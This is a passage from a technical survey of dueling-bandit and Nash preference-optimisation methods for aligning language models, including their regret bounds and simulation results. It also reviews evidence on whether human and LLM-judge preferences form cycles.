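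- *The error matters only where the policies differ.* A policy beats itself exactly half the time under both the true matrix and the estimate, so the estimate can't be wrong about that comparison. The main part of X is therefore at most eD/4 for the logistic curve.
- *A distant rival must gain a lot.* The penalty is strongly convex, so if the best reply to π̂ is at a distance D, it gains at least D²/(2η) over simply copying π̂. Hence D ≤ √(2ηX).

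Substituting the second fact into the first gives X ≤ (e/4)√(2ηX), so X is at most ηe²/8. Adding a smaller term omitted above gives the full bound, (η/8 + 1/4)e². At η = 10 this is 1.5e², with no exponential factor. The argument doesn't use the formula for the equilibrium, so it also applies to entropy penalties, the chi-squared divergence and mixtures of several reference models.

To turn this into a regret bound, Lee and colleagues assume that the learner has an exploration policy whose answers vary in every direction of the feature space. The constant C_min measures how much they vary in the least explored direction. Greedy sampling then draws its second answer from this policy and has regret of order

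min{η d⁴ (log T)²/C_min, d²√(T/C_min)},

ignoring logarithms in the second term. The bound stays useful as the penalty vanishes, when the √T term takes over. But C_min is at most 1/d, so with ten features the factor in front of η(log T)² is at least 100,000.

A second algorithm explores first and then commits to one policy. If Θ has rank 2r, the algorithm's regret is of order √(ηrT)/C_min². The number of features no longer appears explicitly in the bound, but 1/C_min² is at least d². Lee and colleagues illustrate their bounds with preliminary numerical experiments.

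### Exploring without fitting a preference model

The methods above fit a preference function and then solve a game, and both steps are expensive for a language model. Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) instead updates the policy directly. With step size s, its ideal update is

π_next(a) ∝ π(a)^(1−s/η) · π₀(a)^(s/η) · exp(s P(a,π)).

Setting π_next = π recovers the equilibrium formula. With s = η, the update is the simple iteration that can spiral away from the equilibrium, and smaller steps prevent this. As in direct preference optimization, the normalising constant cancels when the learner compares two answers, so training can fit differences in log-probability to the judge's choices without a separate preference model.

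*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that INPO can explore very badly. INPO learns only from answers that its current policy gives, and the policy may never give the answers that would reveal its weaknesses. The paper constructs a problem on which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy INPO produces has at least a constant shortfall until the number of samples reaches about δe^(η/4)/4. For η = 100 and δ = 0.05, that is about 900 million samples.

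Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), has three steps per round:

1. It draws pairs of answers, one from a recent policy and one from an *explorer* policy. The judge then compares every answer collected so far with fresh answers from the current policy, which gives a direct estimate of its win rate.
2. It fits the new policy to the ideal update, with an extra term that rewards high probability on the current policy's own recent answers. This keeps each step small.
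3. It picks the next explorer by looking for answers on which the new policy and some alternative policy disagree most in log-probability, relative to their disagreement on the pairs collected so far.

Step 3 is similar to how Ye and colleagues choose the enhancer, except that the uncertainty is about policies instead of preference functions. The regret bound is of order √T, and for weak penalties it grows roughly as η² instead of exponentially. The proof assumes that the policy class contains the ideal update of every policy not already close to the equilibrium.

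Without a preference model, the judge has to make many more comparisons. Since step 1 compares all earlier answers with the latest policy, round t takes on the order of t³ comparisons, and 100 rounds take about 26 million in total. The regret bound also has large constants. At η = 100, the bound on average regret stays above 1 for about three trillion rounds, even ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the policy class.

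A second algorithm, Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO), goes back to fitting a preference function and solving the game. For each prompt it searches for the most uncertain answer, whereas Ye and colleagues search for an uncertain policy. Its regret is of order ηd log T, so logarithmic regret does not require an exponential factor. The result doesn't show whether greedy sampling can also avoid that factor.

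| Method | Where the exploratory answer comes from | Growth with T | Growth with η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | the most uncertain policy | √T | none |
| Wu and colleagues | the reference model | log T | about e^(9η) |
| Lee and colleagues (greedy) | a policy that covers all features | (log T)² | η/C_min |
| ENPO | an explorer policy | √T | about η² |
| BENPO | the most uncertain answer | log T | η |

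Nan and colleagues list the greedy method of Lee and colleagues among the methods with an exponential factor, while Lee and colleagues say that their coverage assumption removes it. The factor does not appear explicitly in the theorem, but it can be hidden in C_min. If the exploration policy is the reference model, and some feature appears in only one in 22,000 of its answers, C_min is at most 1/22,000.

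ENPO's search for an explorer still takes too much computation for a language model. In their experiments, Nan and colleagues used a simplified version, Direct ENPO (DENPO), which approximates the explorer without a separate search. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with three training runs per setting. The penalty strengths correspond to η from 400 to 1,600, where the exponential bounds have no practical meaning.

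At the default step size, DENPO won 52.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o-mini as judge, against 53.7% for INPO and 34.8% for the starting model. With a step eight times as large and a penalty a quarter as strong, DENPO rose to 58.3% while INPO fell to 30.2%. With each method at its best setting, DENPO led by 4.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.3 points on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

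INPO collapsed at large steps, which suggests that much of DENPO's advantage comes from the term that keeps updates small. This comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of exploration. The experiment also didn't test cyclic preferences, which these methods were designed to handle, because the training feedback came from a reward model and so contained no cycles.

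## Tests in simulation and with live users

Many of the bounds in the earlier sections are informative only for very long runs. Simulations show how the algorithms behave in shorter runs, where the one with the best bound often doesn't have the lowest regret.

### Building a simulated judge

A simulation starts from a complete preference matrix. When the learner picks options i and j, the program declares i the winner with probability P(i,j), independently of all earlier results. The experimenter knows the matrix, so the program can calculate regret exactly.

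Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, used matrices from three kinds of source:

- *Invented numbers.* In one four-option matrix, the winner beats each rival 60% of the time, while the other three beat one another 90% of the time in a cycle.
- *A survey.* A matrix for 16 kinds of sushi comes from a dataset of people's sushi preferences.
- *Search engines.* The options are rankers, functions that order documents for a query. Zoghi and colleagues had derived a matrix for 136 rankers from a Microsoft dataset that labels documents by relevance. A smaller matrix, for six rankers, comes from experiments on the search engine of arXiv.org.

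Wu and Liu averaged results over 500 runs for lists of fewer than ten options and over ten runs for lists of more than 100. They also shuffled the options before each run. The shuffling matters because on one matrix a competing algorithm, ECW-RMED, did very well with the options in their published order and much worse after shuffling.

### The best bound and the lowest regret

Double Thompson Sampling, the algorithm that Wu and Liu proposed, draws plausible win probabilities at random and acts on them. If option i has beaten option j in 6 of 10 comparisons, the draw comes from a beta distribution centred near 0.58, and about 27% of draws favour j. After 60 wins in 100, only about 2% do. In each round the algorithm

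1. uses confidence intervals to set aside options that are unlikely to be the winner,
2. draws a probability for every pair and picks the remaining option that beats the most others under the draw, and
3. draws again for that option's possible opponents and picks the one with the highest probability of beating it, leaving out any that the intervals already show to be better.

The chosen option is also a candidate opponent, with its probability of beating itself set to one half. If every other opponent's draw is below one half, the algorithm compares the option with itself, which is how it eventually settles on the winner.

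Its main rival was RMED, from Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*. When there is a Condorcet winner, RMED's regret in very long runs approaches the theoretical minimum, including its constant factor. That minimum depends on how often a learner must compare each losing option. In a run of T comparisons, this is about log T divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and one half, where p is the probability that the winner beats the option. In one of the five-ranker matrices that Wu and Liu used, the winner beats the runner-up 53.5% of the time. The formula gives about 5,600 comparisons of those two in a run of a million, and about 730 for the other three rankers combined.

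The proven bound for Double Thompson Sampling is about five times this minimum on such a matrix, but the algorithm's regret was clearly lower than RMED's. Wu and Liu explain that RMED relies on its current estimates, so a few unlucky results early on can keep it exploring poor options for a long time. The effect disappears from the bound as T grows, but it adds a large constant to the regret of any actual run. A random draw always gives the true winner some chance of being selected. Double Thompson Sampling also beat the upper-confidence algorithm RUCB and two elimination algorithms, Beat-the-Mean and SAVAGE.

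SAVAGE came first on one invented matrix. There the winner beats every rival only 55% of the time, but the second option beats the other three 95% of the time, so comparing them with it can eliminate them in few comparisons, as the theory predicts. The result also depends on how Wu and Liu measure regret. They count how many fewer rivals the chosen options beat than the winner does, so a narrow loss counts as much as a heavy one. Under the usual gap-based measure, SAVAGE and RMED had about the same regret.

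The elimination step in Double Thompson Sampling rarely removed anything in practical settings, and a version without it sometimes looked better. But on the matrix where SAVAGE came first, the version without elimination spent too long on the second option. When a non-winning option beat a Copeland winner, that version never settled on the winners.

When no option beat all the others, the regret of Beat-the-Mean, RUCB and RMED grew rapidly because they kept searching for a Condorcet winner. In this setting, with five rankers, Wu and Liu's refined version, which breaks ties by estimated regret, had less than a tenth of the regret of Copeland Confidence Bound. Its regret was also steadier than that of ECW-RMED. After a million comparisons, the standard deviation was 13% of the mean, compared with almost 200% for ECW-RMED.

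The proofs guarantee little at the settings the experimenters chose. The confidence intervals in Double Thompson Sampling have half-width √(α log t/n), and the theorem requires α to be above 0.5. Wu and Liu used 0.51. At that value, their formula allows a pair's upper limit to fall below the true probability in about two million rounds, more than a million-round run contains. Saha and Gaillard used 0.6 in their tests, for which the formula gives about 2,500 rounds.

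In *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2017) also found that Double Thompson Sampling did best in tests where preferences came from hidden scores. They tuned its learning rate on separate simulated data, an advantage a learner facing new users may not have.

A smaller constant in a regret bound sometimes does predict lower regret in experiments. *Dueling Bandits: From Two-dueling to Multi-dueling* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) modifies an algorithm that runs a separate bandit learner for each option. After each comparison, the original algorithm updates only one of the two learners involved, while the new version updates both. This change nearly halves the constant in the proven bound, and regret in simulation fell by about half. The new version also outperformed Beat-the-Mean, SAVAGE and Scalable Copeland Bandits, but the comparison did not include RMED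 or Double Thompson Sampling.

### Long lists and small gaps

Wang and Ding (2026) tested much longer lists in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*. Their method, TG-ITE, is a knockout tournament. It compares two options until a confidence interval excludes 1/2, sends the winner to the next round, and finally compares the overall champion with itself. The Condorcet winner should win all its matches, so cycles among the other options don't matter.

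One test had 256 options. The winner beat every other option by a margin of 0.30, and the others beat one another in cycles by a margin of 0.38. Wang and Ding assign a penalty of 1 to every comparison except the winner against itself. The table gives averages over 30 runs of 100,000 comparisons each.

| Algorithm | Regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| TG-ITE, told the length of the run | 22,020 | 270 |
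| Versatile-DB | 25,890 | 1,490 |
| WR-TINF, designed for weak regret | 55,200 | 1,790 |
| Winner Stays | 56,350 | 20,780 |
| TG-ITE, not told the length | 62,760 | 370 |

Versatile-DB, from Saha and Gaillard, does well here without being given the length of the run, but its regret bounds are far above its actual regret. Each charged comparison adds between 0.15 and 0.30 to the gap-based regret, so its total was at most about 7,800. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* gives it a worst-case bound, which comes to about 20,200, and a gap-dependent bound, which comes to about 197,000, although no learner's regret could exceed 30,000 in this test.

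TG-ITE loses so much when it doesn't know the length of the run partly because it discards all earlier results each time it repeats the tournament at a higher level of confidence. It does this to keep the analysis simple. In a longer test, it used 2.94 times as many comparisons to identify the winner as a version that kept the earlier results, though that version has no guarantee yet.

Wang and Ding then kept the winner's lead at 0.30 and narrowed the gaps between the losing options. The next table shows how many comparisons TG-ITE needed to identify the winner with an allowed error of 10%.

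| Gap between losing options | Comparisons | Comparisons if told the winner's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 12,800 | 3,730 |
| 0.20 | 52,160 | 6,950 |
| 0.10 | 243,640 | 8,940 |
| 0.05 | 1,117,850 | 9,490 |
| 0.025 | 5,075,970 | 9,620 |

Once the gap is 0.20 or smaller, each halving multiplies the number of comparisons by about 4.6, close to what the bound predicts. Nearly all of these comparisons are spent on matches between options that will lose anyway. A learner that knows the winner's lead can cut these matches short. If the lead is 0.30 and the allowed error per match is 0.001, the learner can stop a match that is still close after 47 comparisons and advance either option, because such a pair is unlikely to include the winner.

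Without that knowledge, none of 100 runs finished identifying the winner within a million comparisons when the gap was 0.05. Winner Stays had a regret of about 85,000 on the same problem. Small gaps between the losing options can reverse the ranking of the algorithms. TG-ITE had about a tenth of the weak regret of WR-TINF when the winner's lead was 0.05 and the other gaps were 0.20, but WR-TINF did better when the losing options were nearly tied. A single test matrix can therefore favour almost any of these algorithms. Wang and Ding did not test MidSearch, whose bound depends only on the winner's gaps, or any upper-confidence or posterior-sampling method.

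The proofs also allow for more errors than the methods made in testing. In the main identification test, five methods each ran 100 times on lists of 8 to 256 options and found the correct winner every time. Two of the five have guarantees that assume strong stochastic transitivity, which the cyclic matrices in this test violate. A method can work well outside its assumptions, although two of the methods here were also given a tolerance calculated from the winner's true lead.

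### Comparing more than two options

A search engine can mix results from several rankers into one list, and a clinician can rank several treatments. *Multi-dueling* algorithms choose a set of m options to show together. If the judge's answer determines the winner of every pair in the set, showing eight options yields 28 pairwise comparisons at once.

Du and colleagues extended RUCB to this case. If all the options that could still be the winner fit in the set, their algorithm, MultiRUCB, shows them all. Otherwise, it includes the current leading candidate half the time and fills the other places at random from the possible winners. The main term of its regret bound is proportional to (m+1)/(m−1), where m is the size of the set. This factor is 3 for pairs, 1.29 for sets of eight and 1.13 for sets of sixteen, so most of the guaranteed improvement comes from the first few extra options.

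Tests of MultiRUCB used 24 search rankers, with sets of up to 8 or 16, over 50 runs. MultiRUCB had the lowest regret and the smallest variance of the four algorithms, and it was the only one with a regret bound for finite runs. It beat a posterior-sampling method from Sui and colleagues, so the advantage of posterior sampling in pairwise tests did not carry over to these tests.

Larger sets are less useful if the judge names only the overall winner. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, a 2026 paper with proofs but no simulations, handles this case by filling the set with copies of two options. It assumes the judge picks the winner as if comparing two randomly chosen entries in the set. With four copies of each option, 12 of the 28 possible pairs match an option with itself and provide no information. A 60% preference then appears as about 56%, and the learner needs roughly three times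 as many rounds to detect it.

Some learners receive numerical ratings as well as comparisons. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) tested this setting with 16 options, 200,000 rounds and 100 runs. The two algorithms that combined both kinds of feedback had lower regret than algorithms that did not, on both the rating and the comparison measures.

### What a simulated judge leaves out

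All these simulated judges answer independently, and their preferences never change. Some departures from these assumptions do little harm. If a judge answers at random 20% of the time, every gap shrinks by a fifth, so the learner needs about 56% more comparisons, but the winner stays the same.

Drift in preferences is more serious. If option 1 wins 600 of its first 1,000 comparisons with option 2 and tastes then reverse, its overall win rate takes another 1,000 comparisons to fall to 50%. A learner that has already eliminated option 2 cannot detect the change. Wu and Liu expect posterior sampling to cope better with slow drift, but the preference matrices in their experiments stayed fixed. They did test delayed results, which are common in real systems because feedback is often processed in batches. As the delay grew, ECW-RMED's regret rose much faster than Double Thompson Sampling's.

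Real judges may also favour whichever option appears first. Wu and Liu assume that display order has no effect. If appearing first adds five percentage points to an option's chance of winning, an option that should win 48% of the time wins 53%. Randomising the order removes this bias on average.

The choice of matrix can also make a test easier. Du and colleagues chose 24 rankers that formed a complete order with a best option. Wu and Liu removed near-ties with gaps below 0.003 from their tests with 16 and 32 rankers so that long-run behaviour would appear within a manageable number of rounds. Separating a pair with a gap of 0.003 takes on the order of 110,000 comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

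Wu and Liu also kept a five-ranker matrix whose top three rankers form a cycle, with gaps of only 0.016 to 0.019. The elimination algorithm RR-DB would have to compare each pair about 47,000 times before it wrongly removed one of the three.

### Clicks, players and patients

The six-ranker arXiv.org matrix comes from real visitors' clicks on interleaved lists, which mix the results of two rankers, and measuring preferences this way doesn't assume hidden scores. One ranker beat each of the other five, but it won only 54% to 61% of the comparisons. Telling a 54% preference from an even split takes about 1,150 comparisons per pair at 5% error, even if the experimenter fixes the number in advance. A busy search engine can collect that many. But Wu and Liu tested their algorithms only on results simulated from the finished matrix. The algorithms never chose what a visitor saw, so their low regret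 in this test does not show how they would perform on a live site.

In online games, matches provide the comparisons. Bengs and colleagues give the example of Xbox's ranking system, TrueSkill, which estimates a hidden skill for each player. This approach assumes much more than the arXiv.org experiments do.

Medical treatment offers far fewer comparisons. Du and colleagues describe therapies that help patients recover movement. A patient's response is hard to measure, and clinicians judge which of two treatments worked better. Trials are slow and expensive, so the researchers propose comparing several treatments at once. Their model gives each treatment a hidden score.

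Wang and Ding's results suggest why a method without scores would work poorly here. With only eight options and a winner that beat each rival 82% of the time, their fastest method needed about 250 comparisons. If the winner won 60% of the time, the usual 1/Δ² rule, where Δ is the winner's margin above 50%, would raise this to about 2,500. A patient trying out settings on a nerve stimulator or a walking aid could not make that many comparisons.

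One remedy is to assume, as LOG-DUELLI does, that similar settings have similar scores. Sui and colleagues designed their algorithm to extend to options related in this way. A cycle in a patient's preferences would violate the assumption, but a few dozen comparisons would usually be too few to reveal one.

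## Measurements: do human preferences cycle?

A cycle in recorded comparisons has three possible explanations. One person may really prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each person may have a consistent ranking while the majority preferences form a cycle. Or the true preferences may contain no cycle, and random errors in a few answers produced one in the data.

Three people are enough for a majority cycle. In the earlier example, they rank three answers as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, so each answer loses to one of the others by two votes to one. In a larger population, the groups holding these rankings can differ in size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) points out that the majority preference cycles whenever each group is less than half of the population. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, for example, 65% of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2,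 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 60% prefer 3 to 1.

Noise produces many cycles when comparisons are few. Suppose option 1 beats option 2 and option 2 beats option 3, each with probability 0.6, and option 1 beats option 3 with probability 0.69, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. With one comparison per pair, the results form a cycle 22% of the time, compared with 25% for a judge who tosses a coin. With 31 comparisons per pair, the rate falls to about 2%.

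Strong cycles are easier to interpret than weak ones. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if everyone is consistent, the three winning percentages add up to at most 200. Three majorities of 70% would therefore be evidence that some individuals are inconsistent, while three majorities of 60% could come from consistent people who disagree.

### One person's choices

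Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, a paper first released in 2022, reanalysed two experiments that other researchers had designed to look for cycles. In the first, 60 people chose between lotteries, facing each of 20 pairs 12 times under each of four conditions. In the second, 30 people faced each of ten pairs 20 times. A person's most frequent choices formed a cycle in 20.8% of the possible cases in the first experiment and 15.4% in the second. (These figures include cycles of more than three lotteries.)

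Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to separate preference from noise. People take longer over close decisions and make more errors in them, so errors tend to be slow. The researchers infer that a person prefers x to y only if the person chooses x at least as often as y among choices made within one second, within two seconds, and within every other time limit. Under their assumptions, no model of noisy choice can then reverse the preference.

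One participant preferred a 41% chance of $400 to a 38% chance of $425, and the 38% chance of $425 to a 35% chance of $450, but also preferred the 35% chance of $450 to the 41% chance of $400. All three preferences passed the test. In this pattern, which was the most common, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance, but went back to the largest prize when the total sacrifice looked too large.

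In the first experiment, the response times were enough to determine every preference in 20.8% of possible cycles, and 19.2% of those were cyclic. In the second, the figures were 54.3% and 13.8%. Confirmed cycles therefore made up roughly 4% of all possible cycles in the first experiment and 6% to 8% in the second. The true rates could be higher, because the method leaves many cases undecided.

They could also be lower. The theorem treats choice frequencies and response times as exactly known, but each estimate in the second experiment comes from about 20 choices. The participant above chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one 60% of the time, or about 12 times in 20. Someone choosing at random would pick it at least 12 times in 20 a quarter of the time. The test guards against careless choices, but it can still give a wrong result when the sample is small.

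Researchers have argued over whether human preferences cycle since 1969, when Amos Tversky reported cyclic choices that others later attributed to noise. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) shows that choices alone can't distinguish a large class of cyclic preferences from consistent preferences that vary at random, which helps explain why the argument has lasted. Experimenters need additional data, such as response times, to tell them apart. Repeating each choice helps to measure the noise. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) presented each choice 60 times over 30 sessions and estimated a separate error rate for every person and problem. A laboratory test tailored to theories of intransitive choice under uncertainty found few cycles and could not rule out random error as their cause.

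Together, the lottery experiments are good evidence that some individuals have cyclic preferences. They provide little evidence about how often this happens with chatbot answers, because the experimenters chose lotteries likely to reveal cycles.

### Majorities

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reanalysed two datasets in which people had compared every pair of options in a set. In one, 31 people chose between all 136 pairs of 17 snacks. In the other, people judged which of two distorted images looked more like an original, with 40 answers for each of 4,800 pairs. The paper checked every group of three, four and five options for majority cycles.

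| Options in the set | Snack sets with a cycle | Image sets with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 26.4% | 7.3% |

The rate rises quickly because a set of five contains ten sets of three, and a cycle in any of them counts.

In one cycle, majorities preferred M&M's to Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks to Reese's, and Reese's to M&M's. Each majority was 18 out of 31 people (58.1%). Tossing a fair coin 31 times would give at least 18 heads about 24% of the time, so sampling error may explain some of these cycles.

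Stable differences in taste could explain the rest. Si found that a mixture of people with consistent preferences could reproduce the results for every set of snacks and for more than 99% of the image sets. A separate task, in which the same 31 people compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times, supports this explanation for the snacks. For Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 people gave the same answer all ten times for each. Of those 26, nine placed the bar below Fruit Snacks and above M&M's, and six had the opposite order. The image data don't identify who gave which answer, so nobody can check the explanation person by person for the images.

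Majority cycles are rarer in elections. Among 883 three-candidate contests extracted from ballots held by the Electoral Reform Society, with 350 to 1,957 voters each, 0.7% had a cycle. A similar analysis of American survey data from 1970 to 2004 found 0.4%. A summary of 37 older studies reports 25 cycles in 265 elections (9.4%), but researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle.

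Cycles seem to be much rarer when there are more voters. Andrew Myers, who runs an online polling service, found cycles in 17% of nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Sample size may not explain the whole drop, because small polls may also differ in subject and number of options. Cycles in large elections can depend on very small margins. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, one candidate in the cycle beat another by 11,370 votes to 11,322.

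Majority cycles may be more common among chatbot answers than among election candidates. If voters and candidates lie on a single left–right line and each voter prefers the nearer candidate, a majority cycle is impossible. But chatbot answers differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else, and people may weigh these differently.

### How often is there a Condorcet winner?

Elimination needs a Condorcet winner. With three options and no ties, there is one exactly when the preferences don't form a cycle. With more options, there can be a winner even if inferior options form a cycle. But if there is no winner, there must be a cycle, because every option loses to another, and moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it eventually leads back to an earlier option.

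Si's figures therefore imply that, apart from ties, a Condorcet winner existed in at least 96% of the sets of three snacks, 87% of the sets of four and 74% of the sets of five. For sets of images of the same sizes, the minimums are 99%, 97% and 93%.

When voters rank candidates at random, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of candidates grows. In simulations with 25 voters, there was no Condorcet winner 8.4% of the time with three candidates, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten. More realistic simulations place voters and candidates as points in a space of opinions, so that similar voters rank candidates similarly. In these simulations, with 201 voters and five candidates, a Condorcet winner was missing at most 2% of the time.

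*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* reports that MSLR-WEB10k, a Microsoft dataset for web search, has no Condorcet winner. The dataset records the relevance of documents to queries, so an experimenter must choose which ranking methods to compare, and whether a winner exists can depend on that choice. We therefore can't infer from this result how often a winner exists across search engines in general.

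### AI judges in place of people

Much of the human comparison data for language models can't show a cycle. A cycle requires at least three answers to the same prompt and a comparison of every pair, so a dataset with two answers per prompt can't contain one, even if people's preferences do cycle. Researchers can collect comparisons of every pair much more cheaply from AI judges.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges to compare models' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval. They presented each pair in both orders, called the judge twice for each order, and averaged the results. They then took three models at a time and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences were inconsistent.

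GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% in both cases, slightly below the 25% expected from coin tosses, so its cycles probably reflect a failure to tell the answers apart more than a stable cyclic preference. Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, contributed to the cycles but did not account for all of them. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to fix the problem with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

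When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, none of the 1,140 possible trios among 20 models formed a cycle. A learner choosing one of these models would therefore have a clear order to follow, but one choosing the best answer to each prompt would still face the cycles found on individual prompts.

These judges are now old. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, tested Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on two tasks where mistakes have serious consequences: deciding who should get homelessness services first, and which emergency patients need treatment most urgently. They measured cycles with the coefficient of consistency, which dates from work by Kendall and Smith. If n options have s_1, …, s_n wins, the number of three-way cycles is

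n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i−1)/2.

The first term counts all sets of three. The second counts those in which one option beats the other two, which are the sets without a cycle. The coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest number possible. For a long list, it is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of sets of three that cycle. A judge who chooses by coin toss therefore scores about 0, and a perfectly consistent judge scores 1.

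Pokharel and colleagues also measured how much the final ranking changed when they ran the same judge again. A judge can do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a judge that picks a random ranking for each run never produces a cycle, while one that always gives the same cyclic answers is perfectly repeatable. In their tests, Llama had the fewest cycles and Qwen had the most stable rankings, and DeepSeek was often between them.

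In the simulated Bradley–Terry data, the coefficient of consistency rose as the list grew, but on the real cases it levelled off. This suggests that the judges' inconsistency may be more than Bradley–Terry noise, though the coefficient might also level off in simulations with differently spaced scores.

A developer who replaces human judges with an AI judge trains on the AI's preferences, including any cycles in them. Those cycles are not evidence about people.

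### The 2025 impossibility result

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when any reward model could represent what a majority prefers. They require only that the model's score r satisfy r(a) > r(b) whenever more than half of people prefer a to b. The size of the difference in scores doesn't matter, so the Bradley–Terry formula need not hold.

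They prove that, without ties, such a score exists if and only if there is no majority cycle. No scores can fit a cycle, as the three-option example showed. If there is no cycle, some option beats all the others. That option gets the highest score, and repeating this step with the remaining options gives the other scores.

Any longer cycle contains a three-way cycle. Suppose 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on around to the last option, which beats 1. If 3 beats 1, options 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle. If 1 beats 3, removing option 2 leaves a cycle one step shorter. Repeating this eventually produces a three-way cycle, so researchers only need to check sets of three.

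The "impossibility" comes from a probability model. Each of m people independently draws a strict ranking of n answers. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general *Luce model*, each answer has a positive weight λ. A person's first choice is answer i with probability λ_i divided by the sum of all the weights, and the person then chooses among the remaining answers in the same way. With at least three people, Liu and colleagues prove that

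probability of a majority cycle ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. In the Luce model these depend on the number of people and on the range of the weights.

When all rankings are equally likely, a long list of answers almost certainly contains a cycle. If three people rank the answers and we split the list into separate groups of three, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others. With 100 answers there are 33 complete groups, so at least one forms a cycle about 85% of the time. With 300 answers, the figure is 99.7%. The true probabilities are higher because cycles can also span different groups.

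A second theorem shows that the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls as the number of answers, n, grows. It falls roughly as n^(−1/2) for three people and as 1/n for any even number of people. Liu and colleagues' simulations match their predicted rate. Their explicit upper bound on the probability is much weaker. Even with three people and equal weights, it stays above 1, so it is uninformative, until there are about 10³⁰ answers.

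The random model is the main limitation. In the Luce model, a person prefers answer i to answer j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores log λ. If the weights differ, the whole population has no majority cycle, and a reward model represents its preferences perfectly. The cycles come from asking only m people. For example, if three answers have weights 4, 2 and 1, the majority cycles 2.5% of the time with three people and less than 0.1% of the time with 101. When all rankings are equally likely, every pair is tied in the population, so the cycles again come from chance majorities among the people asked.

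The weights must also stay within fixed limits however long the list gets, which excludes prompts where one answer is correct and the others are hopeless. A single cycle among the answers counts as a failure, even though 100 answers contain 161,700 sets of three. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them. The theorem about when a score exists holds for any preferences, but the claim that cycles are nearly certain depends on assumptions that real preferences may not satisfy.

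### When a score may be good enough

A defender of reward models can reply that cycles are rare and that those found tend to be weak. If three snacks beat one another in a cycle, each by 58% to 42%, always serving the same snack loses by only that margin to the one that beats it. In the Oakland election, the closest defeat was by about 0.2 percentage points.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, strengthen this reply by showing how much a score can preserve when majorities cycle. Their method ignores enough majority preferences to break every cycle and fits a score to the rest. It never has to ignore a unanimous preference, because unanimous preferences of consistent people can't form a cycle. A Condorcet winner still comes first, because no option beats it, so it isn't part of any cycle. However, these guarantees depend on adjusting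 each answer's score individually. New answers have no such adjustment, and the part of the score that extends to them may still contradict the majority.

Even without a cycle, a score can fail to rank the majority's choice first. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two people rank the answers 1-2-3 and three people rank them 3-1-2. Answer 3 beats each of the others by three votes to two. But all five people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, so a Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives answer 1 the highest score.

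The rate of cycles is therefore a poor measure of how well the Bradley–Terry model fits. In Si's data, 41.8% of the sets of three snacks and 29.8% of the sets of three images violated strong stochastic transitivity, which the model requires. For example, KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. From these rates, the model predicts that KitKat beats Fruit Snacks 88% of the time, but KitKat won only 61% of the time. Such violations were about ten times as common as cycles among the snacks and over thirty times as common among the images, though some must be sampling error and many would not change which option comes first. Nasipuri and colleagues found that part of the problem comes from how developers fit the score. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, their method had 16% fewer conflicts with majority and unanimous preferences than a linear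 Bradley–Terry fit.

Cycle rates averaged over arbitrary options may also be misleading for training. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when answers were similar in quality, and a language model's answers to a prompt may become more similar in quality as it improves. Cycles could then become more frequent but matter less, because choosing the wrong one among nearly equal answers does little harm. Training experiments are needed to determine whether modelling these cycles produces a better language model.

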